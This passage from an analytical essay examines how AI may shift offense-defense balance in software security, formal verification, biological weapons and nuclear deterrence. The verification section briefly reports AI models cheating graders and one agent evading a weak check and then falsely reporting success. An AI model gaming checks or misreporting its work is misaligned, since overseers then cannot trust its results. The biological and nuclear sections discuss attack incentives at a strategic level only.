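Old equipment would remain a problem for some time after the power knew how to build something better. If it had a billion outdated controllers and could replace a million a day, replacing them all would take nearly three years. Testing would also take time when software controls a physical process that simulations do not capture well. The power could shorten the delay by keeping spare machines to run the process while it repairs the others, but it would have to pay for the spares.

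Repairs can create new flaws. If each repair introduces 0.1 new flaws on average, clearing 1,000 flaws takes about 1,100 repairs. At 0.5 it takes 2,000, and at 1 or more the defender can't expect ever to finish. Repairs by mature AI should introduce well below one new flaw each on average, but a power that keeps writing new software has to repair the flaws in that software too. Lohn expects AI to lead to more products, and more complex ones, for defenders to protect. If a power has ten times as much code with a tenth as many flaws per line, the total number of flaws is the same.

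How a defender divides its effort would still matter. If it runs 1,000 different programs and divides its search for flaws evenly among them, an attacker with the same total effort can put 1,000 times as much into one of them. The defender can avoid this by using a few programs everywhere and searching them thoroughly. But then one missed flaw could let an attacker into every system at once, which is called a common-mode failure. Using several independent designs for the most important systems limits that damage, although each design needs its own search.

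Automated repair could also strengthen the incentive to strike first. A zero day is useful only until the defender finds the same flaw. If the defender finds and fixes 5 percent of its remaining flaws each day, a zero day held in reserve has only about an even chance of still working after two weeks. An attacker that has collected enough zero days for a serious attack must use them soon or lose them. This pressure could be strongest while the defender is fixing flaws quickly, and would fade once too few remained for the attacker to collect enough.

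Part of Chismon's argument would also still hold. Attackers get clearer feedback than defenders, and unlike the need for a person to answer for mistakes, this difference doesn't come from how organizations work now. An attacker that finds a working exploit knows it has succeeded, whereas a defender that searches and finds nothing may be secure or may have missed a flaw. More searching makes a missed flaw less likely without ruling it out, though a mathematical proof could rule out some kinds of flaw.

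## Software proved correct by machine

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. The proof rules out every flaw of the kinds the specification covers, including flaws nobody has thought of. For decades, formal verification was far too expensive for most software, but AI is quickly making it cheaper.

### A proof about a one-line program

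Suppose an engineer wants a program that returns the absolute value of a whole number x, so that 5 and −5 both give 5. Verifying it involves four things:

1. The specification states in a formal language what the result must satisfy. Here it must be at least 0, and it must equal either x or −x.
2. The code is "if x is less than 0, return −x; otherwise return x".
3. The proof covers two cases. If x is less than 0, the program returns −x, which is greater than 0. Otherwise it returns x, which is at least 0. Either way the result equals x or −x, so it meets the specification.
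4. A proof checker, which is itself a program, confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. It makes no difference whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

This short proof covers every possible x, not just the values someone tries in a test. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. De Moura argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that testing provides confidence but not the guarantee that a proof does.

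The guarantee depends on the specification. If the engineer forgets to require that the result equal x or −x, a useless program that always returns 0 also passes.

A proof's guarantee also depends on how well its model matches the machine. The proof above treats x as a whole number with no size limit. A computer that stores numbers in 32 bits can usually represent −2,147,483,648 but not 2,147,483,648, so negating the first typically gives the same negative number back. The program then returns a negative result even though the proof is valid.

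The trusted computing base is everything that a proof assumes is correct. It includes the specification, the model of the machine, the proof checker, and any unverified software the program relies on. It also includes the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, unless the proof is about the machine instructions themselves.

### The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so one flaw in it can undermine everything else on the computer. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) verified a small kernel of the same name, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They proved that the C code behaves as a detailed design requires, and that the design behaves as a more abstract specification requires. If the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 never crashes or enters an infinite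 loop, and no malformed request can subvert it.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and 11 into seL4 itself, and was 200,000 lines long. Ordinary use had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the team began to verify it, and verification exposed another 144. Changes also required a lot of work. One simple new feature took a day to write and less than a week to verify, but a set of larger ones took between 1.5 and 2 person-years.

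The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the startup code were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 lines of C as verified and 1,200 lines of assembly and startup code as unverified. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team later extended the proof to the compiled program, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. The team also proved that seL4 can keep programs from reading or altering one another's data. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) points out that the kernel is small partly because it leaves complex jobs such as memory management to programs outside it, and the proof does not cover those programs.

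A faulty compiler can put a flaw into a correct program. Xavier Leroy's CompCert, a compiler for C, comes with a proof that its output does what the original program specifies. Fisher and colleagues report that CompCert took three person-years and about 42,000 lines of code and proof. The programs it compiles run about 12 percent slower than those from a widely used unverified compiler at a standard setting. They suggest that CompCert took less work than the seL4 kernel partly because a compiler's specification is short. The output must mean the same as the input, while a kernel's correct behavior has no such simple description.

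### DARPA's trials on a drone and a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) tested whether verification would stop skilled attackers. Professional testers received the source code and design documents of several vehicles, but the rules excluded physical tampering and attacks on the hardware. In the first six weeks they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took control of a small quadcopter in flight.

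Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved several properties of the whole system. For example, they proved that the system ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. The testers tried again for six weeks and failed to break in.

The next trial included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Its mission computer ran seL4 with two compartments, one for verified security-critical code and one for ordinary, unverified software. The researchers gave the testers full administrator control of the unverified compartment, but in six weeks the testers could not break out of it or disrupt the flight. In another test, they attacked the quadcopter's software from inside during a flight and destroyed its camera program, but its flight controls kept working.

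Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that hackers at the DEF CON conference also failed to break into the verified quadcopter. Attackers had broken into an unverified version through its camera, overwritten the encryption keys for its radio link, and flown it to their own base.

These trials mainly tested the proofs' assumptions, and six weeks of failed attacks by people are weak evidence of how the software would fare against attackers with AI far more capable than people. The more lasting lesson is that most of the software on these vehicles did not need a full proof, because a small verified kernel kept the rest from doing serious harm. A power with a large stock of old programs could protect its most important systems in the same way before it had replaced or verified everything.

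### How verified systems have failed

Unverified components have caused most of the known failures in verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and disks. For instance, one server assumed each request would arrive in one piece and crashed when one did not. Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make the tools accept incorrect programs. The last two were wrong or incomplete specifications.

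Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are hard to write correctly. The code at fault was typically a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Verification had therefore left attackers far less code in which to look for bugs.

Compiler tests produced a similar result. As Fisher and colleagues recount, the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported in 2011 that compiling randomly generated programs had exposed 325 bugs in C compilers, including CompCert. Some of CompCert's bugs were in a part that Leroy had not verified. The others arose because the model of the hardware omitted a limit on the size of number that one instruction could hold. After repairs, six years of processor time spent on testing exposed no further cases in which CompCert produced wrong code.

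AI-written software has also failed in the parts its proofs did not cover. Ten AI agents wrote a file compression program and verified it in the language Lean, including a proof that decompressing any compressed data under one gigabyte restores the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes an AI-run attack that made about 105 million attempts to break the program. The attack found no memory flaws in the verified code, but it found a serious one in the software that runs all Lean programs, and a way to crash an unverified part that reads archive files. A specially made file of 156 bytes could trigger either.

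Wrong specifications are harder to detect because the proof still succeeds. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote verified security software. One encryption component worked correctly for only one set of parameters, and another derived keys with values in the wrong order. Both passed every proof because the specifications did not rule out these errors.

Spectre, a weakness that researchers disclosed in January 2018, is the best-known case of hardware behaving differently from the model used in a proof. Suppose a program has been proved never to read outside a list because it checks each position first. To save time, a processor may guess that the check will succeed and read the data before the check finishes. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the read leaves a trace in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can then recover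 secret data by timing later reads. The proof is still true of its model, which describes what instructions compute but leaves out guesses and timing.

A superintelligent power could design processors without this weakness and verify them too. It would still have to decide which physical effects to model, since power use, heat and radio emissions can also reveal what a chip is doing.

### AI makes proofs much cheaper

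*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) gave AI models thousands of formal specifications, mostly for single functions, and asked for both code and proof. The models succeeded 82 percent of the time in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically. Their success rate was 44 percent in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, where the model has to construct the proof itself. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested models on the same 77 algorithms in all three and found success rates of 40 percent in Dafny, 25 percent in Verus and 8 percent in Lean.

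Models improved quickly. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 43 whole software projects instead of single functions. For 27 of the projects, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the code and proved every specification within 90 minutes per project. It proved 87 percent of the specifications overall, but a single unproved property may be enough for an attacker. The hardest specifications concerned the behavior of the whole project, and their proofs needed long chains of intermediate results.

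Larger efforts have since verified software that many people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved the main security properties of the library behind the Signal messaging app, also at the level of machine instructions (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026).

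The Signal proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor descriptions. Software can check the proofs, so people need to examine only the trusted part, which is about 1/250 as long. One specification can sometimes cover many programs. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes an AI translation of 1,276 statements from one proof language to another, with the same requirement for every statement, that the translation keep the original meaning. The company says this took about two days of human work and estimates that people would have needed 2.75 years without AI.

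Small verification projects have also become cheap. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that several AI models could prove strong properties of part of a decompression program in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. However, the decompressor ran ten times slower than the standard one.

AI now produces long computer-checked proofs in mathematics too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers over a sign error, none of which had Lean code. Even when a proof passes the check, readers still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. This is usually easier in mathematics than in software, where the specification may run to thousands of lines.

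When nobody reads the proofs, a flaw in the checker could let an attacker or a careless AI pass off a false proof as a true one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes flaws of this kind that came to light in August 2026. Lean now includes four additional checkers, one of which Claude wrote and proved consistent. A false proof would have to get past all of them, which is much harder unless they share a flaw.

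AI models also try to cheat. In the Vero tests, graders rejected 14 percent of GPT-5.5's unproved specifications because it had tried to get around the rules. One agent in *The Prover Is the Judge* evaded a weak check and then reported success. A defender can let an untrusted AI write proofs but can't let it change the specification or the checker.

### Would cheap proofs favor the defender?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, the defender is safe only after finding every flaw. With a proof, the defender can reach defensive saturation for the properties the proof covers without anyone listing the flaws. The defender's cost then depends on the size and complexity of its software and does not grow with the attacker's budget.

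Proof also removes two of the defender's other disadvantages. Chismon argued that attackers get clear feedback while defenders often do not, but a proof checker gives defenders clear feedback because it either accepts a proof or rejects it. The other disadvantage is that a repair can introduce new flaws, but running the checker before each update prevents any new flaw of a kind the specification covers.

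However, attackers may benefit first, because trying to prove a program correct often reveals its bugs. Anthropic's project found bugs that had escaped detection for years, and Syme (2026) reports in *Lean Squad* that nearly automatic verification found real bugs in a drone autopilot. A power with a copy of its rival's software could use the same tools to look for exploitable bugs. Verification might therefore follow offensive-then-defensive scaling, with the defender safe only after it has replaced its old software.

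Even then, an attacker would have several ways around the proof. One is to use people who already have access. A proof that a system obeys only authorized commands does not stop an operator who takes a bribe, or a thief with the operator's password. Verification can limit the damage. In the last phase of HACMS, engineers added verified software that kept the helicopter inside a permitted zone, even if a disloyal maintenance worker loaded malicious software. But someone must have the authority to change such limits, and an attacker can target that person instead.

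Attackers can also get in through the supply chain. The same safeguard worked against a camera that came with malicious software installed, because seL4 isolated the camera from the flight controls. It would not have worked if the processor had contained a hidden circuit, since the proof assumed correct hardware. A power that makes its own chips in automated factories could avoid foreign suppliers, but it would still need to check that each chip matches its design.

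Almost none of these proofs cover physical tampering. HACMS excluded it partly because a remote attack can hit many systems at once, while physical attacks on the same scale take far more resources. That difference could shrink if small robots become cheap enough to send to every target.

Denial of service means stopping a system from working without taking control of it. The HACMS engineers proved that the quadcopter would eventually act on every valid command that reached it, but jamming can prevent commands from arriving. An attacker can also cut a cable or flood a network with traffic. A verified system can be designed to fail safely, for example by landing, but a landing may be all the attacker wants.

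Some goals are also very hard to specify. The rule that no program may read another program's memory is easy to state formally, but specifying that the power grid must stay on requires a model of generators, weather, demand and possible sabotage. The goal of a filter that blocks fraudulent messages can't be specified exactly, because fraud has no exact definition. For systems like these, a defender can prove useful properties, such as how the grid's controllers respond to each command, but not that the system meets the goal the defender cares about most.

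Easy verification would therefore give defenders a large advantage against some attacks and a much smaller one against others. Taking over a computer through a software flaw could become nearly impossible, but disrupting a network might remain fairly easy. Verification could also make a rare mistake more damaging. If every important system used the same verified kernel, one error in its specification or processor model could cause all of them to fail in the same way.

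### Provably safe AI

Some researchers want to extend these methods from ordinary software to AI systems and their effects on the world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that building AI to satisfy provable requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They think precise models of physical, digital and social systems could define which actions are allowed. An AI that nobody understands could then be required to prove that each action it recommends is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) adds that, above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate such guarantees, as designers of other safety-critical systems do.

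Recent work supports one part of this plan. Chaudhuri and colleagues let autonomous AI agents write the Signal proofs. They accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed it against the approved specification, so people did not need to trust the agents or understand how they found the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro also predicted that AI would make proof increasingly routine, which is starting to happen for ordinary software.

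Critics mostly object to the other part, the model of the world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove a real AI system would never stray far from its original goal. He adds that a proof based on current physics might no longer apply once physicists revise their theories. Another researcher it quotes says guarantees are impossible for adaptive, fallible systems in unpredictable environments, and a third suspects that no one can prove anything significant about extremely complex systems.

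The third objection now looks too strong for conventional software, given the proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries. It still applies to large neural networks, whose parts have no individual specifications to check against. Goertzel's point about physics would matter less at technological maturity, when few surprises should remain.

The objection about unpredictable environments becomes stronger when the environment includes a rival of equal ability. A specification can cover every message the rival might send, because a message is a sequence of bits and the proof can allow for every possible sequence. To cover every physical action the rival might take, the model would have to include each one that matters, and the rival would be searching for actions the model left out.

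## Biological weapons against societies that do and do not depend on living things

Vaccinating people is much harder than patching software. A company can send one repair to every copy of a program, but a vaccine has to reach each person separately, and the body then takes a week or more to respond. Meanwhile, a contagious agent copies itself at no further cost to the attacker. Many analysts therefore call biology offense-dominant, meaning that an attack costs far less than the defense against it. An essay from the blog The Course Correct describes this view as common among biosecurity specialists and quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who sees an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology but thinks future technology might shift the balance toward defense.

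The usual argument assumes that the defender is a society of people. That assumption may not hold for a superintelligent power whose factories, power plants and weapons run without people.

### The epidemic threshold

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 3, one case leads to 3 new ones, then 9, then 27. If defenses block a fraction x of transmission, each infected person infects only R × (1 − x) others. The outbreak shrinks when that figure is below 1, which requires

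x > 1 − 1/R

The table applies this threshold to several values of R. It assumes that people mix at random and that the vaccine blocks 90 percent of transmission to those who receive it.

| R | New infections in the fifth round, from one case | Transmission the defender must block | Share of people who need the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 50% | 56% |
| 3 | 243 | 67% | 74% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 80% | 89% |
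| 10 | 100,000 | 90% | 100% |

The effects of independent defenses multiply. Three measures that each block half of transmission together let one-eighth of it through. That lowers an R of 3 to about 0.4, which ends the outbreak, but lowers an R of 10 only to 1.25. A fourth such measure would lower it to about 0.6.

Once each case leads to fewer than one other on average, an outbreak shrinks by itself, and the attacker has to infect more people directly to do more harm. If each case leads to 0.5 others, every person the attacker infects results in 2 cases in total, including the first. At 0.9, the total is 10. A defense that only reduces the number to 0.9 would therefore stop a natural outbreak that began with one traveler, but an attacker who infected a million people at once could still cause ten million cases.

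Defenses that fail to bring R below 1 can still give the defender more time. Suppose R is 3 and each round of infection takes 5 days. Starting from one case, the round that ends on day 50 produces about 59,000 new infections. If the defender blocks 60 percent of transmission, R falls to 1.2 and the same round produces about 6. The outbreak would then still be very small if a vaccine arrived on day 50.

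Early detection helps for the same reason. Finding the outbreak 15 days sooner means finding it three rounds of infection earlier, when it has one twenty-seventh as many new cases. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring, and they want systems that are always ready.

### Trials of cleaner air

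Filters, germicidal ultraviolet light and masks work even when no one knows which agent is spreading, so a defender can have them in place before an attack. Filters and ultraviolet light remove or kill microbes very well in laboratories, but their results in occupied buildings have been much weaker.

Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested ultraviolet air cleaners in four Australian care homes for 110 weeks. They divided each home into two matched zones and alternated which zone had the light on. Residents had 227 respiratory infections with the light on and 248 with it off. The rate was 9 percent lower with it on, a difference chance could easily explain. A second analysis, added because the trial ran longer than planned, found a statistically significant reduction of 12 percent. Blocking 12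 percent of transmission would lower an R of 3 only to about 2.6.

Air filters did no better in a larger trial. University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* describes a randomized comparison of 91 English homes with 1,158 participating residents, in which the homes given filters had as many respiratory infections as the others. Each home in the filter group received up to five filters for communal areas and bedroom filters for up to 16 residents. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* suggests that purifiers work only with proper use, but the Bristol team found that most homes followed the instructions. The filters may have failed to clean the air, which nobody measured, or the infections may have spread in other ways, such as by touch.

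Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) did find a large effect in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, a trial of lamps whose shorter wavelength makes them safe to shine directly into occupied rooms, within exposure limits. A Danish care home with the lamps in its common rooms had 88 percent fewer infections needing hospital treatment than homes without them. If the lamps cut transmission by that much everywhere, they could stop an agent with an R of 8.

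However, a second home with lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms had only 31 percent fewer infections, and that result was also compatible with no effect. If the lamps caused the improvement, adding more of them should not have made it smaller. The researchers did not assign homes at random, the home with the best result also cleaned its common rooms daily, and one author is affiliated with the company that makes the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary.

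A French trial should give a fairer test of conventional ultraviolet light. According to its protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, 12 nursing homes installed 848 identical-looking devices. Hidden filters blocked the light in half the homes during one winter and in the other half during the next, ending in April 2026, so residents and staff could not tell which devices worked.

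These trials give little support to the idea that a few devices per building could stop an epidemic, but they are a poor test of what a rich and determined defender could do. Residents of the Australian homes spent much of their time in bedrooms without the devices. A power with automated factories could clean the air in every room, vehicle and workplace.

How much masks reduce transmission depends heavily on how consistently people wear them. Suppose a mask stops 90 percent of the infectious particles passing through it in either direction. If everyone wears one during 60 percent of their contacts, independently of one another, transmission falls by 79 percent. At 95 percent of contacts, it falls by 98 percent, enough to bring even an R of 10 below 1. But people take masks off to eat and sleep, so infection within households would be hard to prevent.

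Mature technology could also make vaccines much faster. AI might design one within hours, and automated factories might make enough for everyone within days. Much of the remaining delay would then be the time the body takes to build immunity. If the whole process took 15 days, an outbreak with an R of 3 would grow from 100 cases to 2,700 before the vaccine worked. A defender who detected outbreaks early could easily survive that. But the attacker would be just as capable, and could look for an agent that the defender's detectors and vaccines handled badly.

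### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses one of them almost exclusively. Mirror bacteria would consist entirely of the opposite forms. None exist, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce them from existing life. Scientists might eventually be able to make them in a laboratory.

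In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries urged in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. One of them, Kate Adamala, had previously worked toward making mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

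The main concern about mirror bacteria is that they might escape both immune systems and the natural predators of bacteria, which evolved to recognize ordinary bacteria. They could infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. The epidemic threshold would then offer much less protection, because people could still catch the bacteria from soil or water even if they stopped infecting one another.

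Filters would trap mirror bacteria as effectively as ordinary ones, because filtration does not depend on the handedness of molecules. WHO expects that scientists could develop new drugs and vaccines for people, although making and distributing them in time would be extremely difficult. It thinks protecting every affected species and the wider environment would probably be impossible.

Some scientists consider the warning too pessimistic. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) quotes one critic, Perrin, who thought it gave too little attention to how the immune system could respond, to how much it takes for a microbe to cause disease, and to the many existing drugs. WHO agrees that a few existing antibiotics should work but says most would not. Researchers can test some of these points with individual mirror molecules, which are not alive, but only making the organism would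 settle the question completely.

WHO and the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* say mirror life is at least a decade away, and RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) says it is 10 to 30 years away. It could arrive sooner than these estimates if AI takes over most research. The UN board also warns that continued progress will reduce the cost and let more groups attempt it.

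The UN board has called for a global forum to agree on red lines well before mirror life becomes feasible. The United States Government (2026) went further in July by barring federal funding for creating mirror organisms, as part of a wider policy on dangerous research. Stopping privately funded work would take further legislation, and the policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

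The American Society for Microbiology also criticizes the wider policy, saying in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the banned categories are so broad that the policy will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Research on how to defend against an agent often resembles research on how to make it more dangerous, so a ban can slow both.

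### When both powers depend on people

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), the physicist Mark Gubrud thought a germ programmed to kill only chosen people was possible. He dismissed it as a weapon because it would be dangerous to its makers, probably easy to defend against, and useless against an enemy who "doesn't depend on people to run his war machine".

The danger to its makers matters most when both powers depend on people. A contagious agent may spread back to the country that released it, so an attack makes sense only if

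G > q × L

where G is what the attacker expects to gain, q is the probability that the agent comes back, and L is what the attacker would lose if it did. If G is 50, L is 100 and q is 0.9, the expected loss is 90 and the attack isn't worthwhile. This fear may be one reason why states have not used biological weapons more, even as tools such as genome sequencing have become far cheaper.

Defenses can remove that deterrent by accident. The Course Correct describes a hypothetical country that fortifies its borders against invasion. One of its neighbors has a secret stock of biological weapons but has never used them, because it can't afford to protect its own people from the infection. The walls keep travelers from carrying the disease back, so the neighbor can now attack safely. In the formula, if the walls reduce q from 0.9 to 0.2, the expected loss falls to 20 and the attack becomes worthwhile.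 According to the essay, the walls might not have this effect if many people still crossed the border, and an alliance with the neighbor could remove the motive altogether.

Good medical defenses have a similar effect, because a power that can vaccinate all its people within days has less to fear from its own weapon. If only one power can do this, it can attack with much less risk, but if both can, the weapon is of little use to either. An attacker might also vaccinate its people before releasing the agent, but vaccinating hundreds of millions of people would be hard to hide, and a rival that noticed could copy the vaccine.

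The threat of retaliation is a second deterrent, but only if the victim can tell who was responsible. That is harder with an outbreak, which may look natural for weeks, than with a missile, which has a launch site. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore treat the ability to trace an attack to its source as a form of deterrence.

### When only one does

Now suppose power A runs entirely on machines and has no people to protect, while power B is a human society. L is then close to zero for A, so A has little reason to fear the agent's return, however contagious the agent is. B can't retaliate in kind, because A has nobody to infect. B can deter A only with other threats, such as destroying A's data centers and factories.

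A could even use agents that no human society would dare to release, such as mirror bacteria. Every government that depends on people has a selfish reason to support a ban on mirror bacteria, because an accident or an attack could destroy its own society. A has a reason to support a ban only if it values people or the living world for their own sake.

B could try to block biological attacks by moving its people into sealed buildings with filtered air, but they would also need food that an agent could not reach. A person eats about 2,400 kilocalories a day, equivalent to a steady 116 watts. If indoor farms turned 1 percent of their electricity into food, they would need about 12 kilowatts per person, or about 1.2 terawatts for 100 million people. That is roughly a third of the electricity the world now generates. If B had far more energy than today's countries, it could supply this, but A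 would not need to and could use the same energy for weapons.

The offense-defense balance would therefore differ greatly between A attacking B and B attacking A, even if both had the same technology. B's best response might be to automate everything it needs to fight and produce, so that A could not win the war by infecting B's people. Its people would remain exposed, but B could still retaliate after an attack, which might deter A.

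### When neither does

If machines do all the fighting and production on both sides, a biological attack can't disable either power. Gubrud described war as a contest to suppress the enemy's capabilities before the enemy suppresses yours, and an epidemic that killed every citizen of either power would leave its missiles and factories untouched.

A rival could still hold the citizens hostage, because a power that cares about its people might make concessions to save them. If both powers care, the fear of infecting their own people still restrains them, although L now measures how much they value those people and no longer includes military losses.

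In the past, a government that let its population die also lost its soldiers, workers and taxes. A fully automated power would lose none of these. Protecting people from disease would take resources away from weapons that the power might need to survive. A power that neglected its people would therefore have a small advantage over one that protected them. Crops and ecosystems would be worse off than people, since they are harder to protect and neither side would need them to fight. A biological agent aimed at one country could also harm others that had not automated.

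If neither power had people or cared about living things, biological weapons would have almost no military use. Bacteria and algae can corrode pipes and clog cooling systems, but operators already control them with filters and chemicals. Artificial replicators that attacked machines directly would be a more serious threat.

### How far AI still depends on people

No AI system today meets Gubrud's condition. If an epidemic disabled most of the workforce, the machines that run AI would eventually stop, though some parts would last much longer than others.

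Electricity would probably fail first. Solar farms can run unattended for long periods, but gas plants need a continuous supply of fuel, and nuclear plants need trained operators. The grid also needs crews to repair power lines after storms and people in control rooms to handle emergencies. Data centers have backup generators, but typically with only enough fuel for a few days.

With a reliable power supply, the computers could run for much longer. If 5 percent of the working computers failed each year and nobody replaced them, 77 percent would still work after five years. Shared equipment is more of a weakness, because a failed pump or transformer can shut down a whole building of working computers.

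A halt in chip production would take the longest to have an effect, since existing chips would keep working. Chip factories already move silicon wafers between machines automatically, but technicians maintain those machines. The factories also rely on chemicals, gases and spare parts from many other companies, most of which need workers too.

Replacing all these workers would take robots that can diagnose and repair unexpected faults, and other robots to build and maintain them. If a supply chain has 1,000 indispensable tasks and robots can do 990 of them, it still stops without people to do the other 10. A large stock of spare parts could delay the stoppage for years. A power could also redesign its equipment so that simple robots can swap out whole modules, which might be easier than building robots as versatile as a human technician.

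A power could become nearly immune to biological attack well before it automated everything. If it needed only 50,000 workers, it could house them in sealed sites with their own air and food. At $1 million per worker, this would cost $50 billion, far less than the same protection for a country of 300 million people. Until the last of their jobs was automated, those workers would have some influence over how the power behaved, since they could refuse to keep the machines running while their relatives outside were dying.

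Two rivals are unlikely to stop depending on people at the same time. The one that is behind might fear that it will soon lose its protection against biological attack, and could be tempted to strike while its rival still needs workers. Neither side could easily tell how far the other had got, because counting the workers in a factory doesn't show how many of them it needs.

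## Nuclear forces built to survive a first strike

Nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy a rival's cities and very hard to protect one's own. Even so, no nuclear power has tried to disarm another, partly because some of the victim's weapons would probably survive and destroy the attacker's cities. This ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is called a second-strike capability. When both sides have it, neither gains by striking first.

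In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways an attacker could take away a rival's ability to retaliate. The attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch them, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

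### Hardening, hiding and moving

A country can protect a missile by putting it in a silo, a reinforced underground shaft that only a very close hit will destroy. It can also hide the missile in a submarine, or move it around on a truck so that an attacker doesn't know where to aim. Britain relies entirely on submarines. The United States has silos and bombers as well as submarines, and Russia and China have missile trucks.

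Having more launchers also helps a force survive. Suppose a country has 200 launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, 10 survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is less than 1 in 28,000, and the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.65 percent per launcher for an even chance of destroying them all.

It matters whether each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others'. If the attack relies on a single trick, such as a stolen list of hiding places, it might have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 200 launchers and a 5 percent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is still 10, but the attacker now has a very good chance of escaping retaliation. Using several kinds of launcher makes it less likely that one trick will defeat them all.

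Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that computers were weakening these protections. In their summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 rate and about 2 at the 2017 rate.

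A country with missiles in silos can launch them before the attacking warheads arrive. But this policy, called launch on warning, leaves only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real.

Lieber and Press also thought that better sensors were making submarines and mobile missiles easier to find. They expected the most powerful countries to keep their forces survivable and weaker ones to struggle, so their argument is less worrying for two equal powers. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines were vulnerable.

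### Searching the ocean

Seawater blocks radar and most light, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Chinese naval researchers estimated how far away American sonar could pick up the sound of a slow submarine in the Miyako Strait, near Japan. Their estimates were 1 to 6 kilometers for an array towed by a ship and 5 to 63 kilometers for a large array on the seabed.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, calculated how long a search would take at such ranges. The scenario assumes that five missile submarines patrol separate regions of 600,000 square kilometers each, and that the attacker knows the boundaries. Two attack submarines search each region at 10 kilometers per hour and detect everything within 10 kilometers on either side. Each pair sweeps 400 square kilometers an hour, so it covers its region in about 63 days.

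That would be long enough to find a stationary target. A moving target may enter an area that the searchers have already checked, so the chance of finding it rises more slowly and never reaches 100 percent. Stefanick found that searchers need about 180 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding each submarine. The chance of finding all five is only about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after 180 days.

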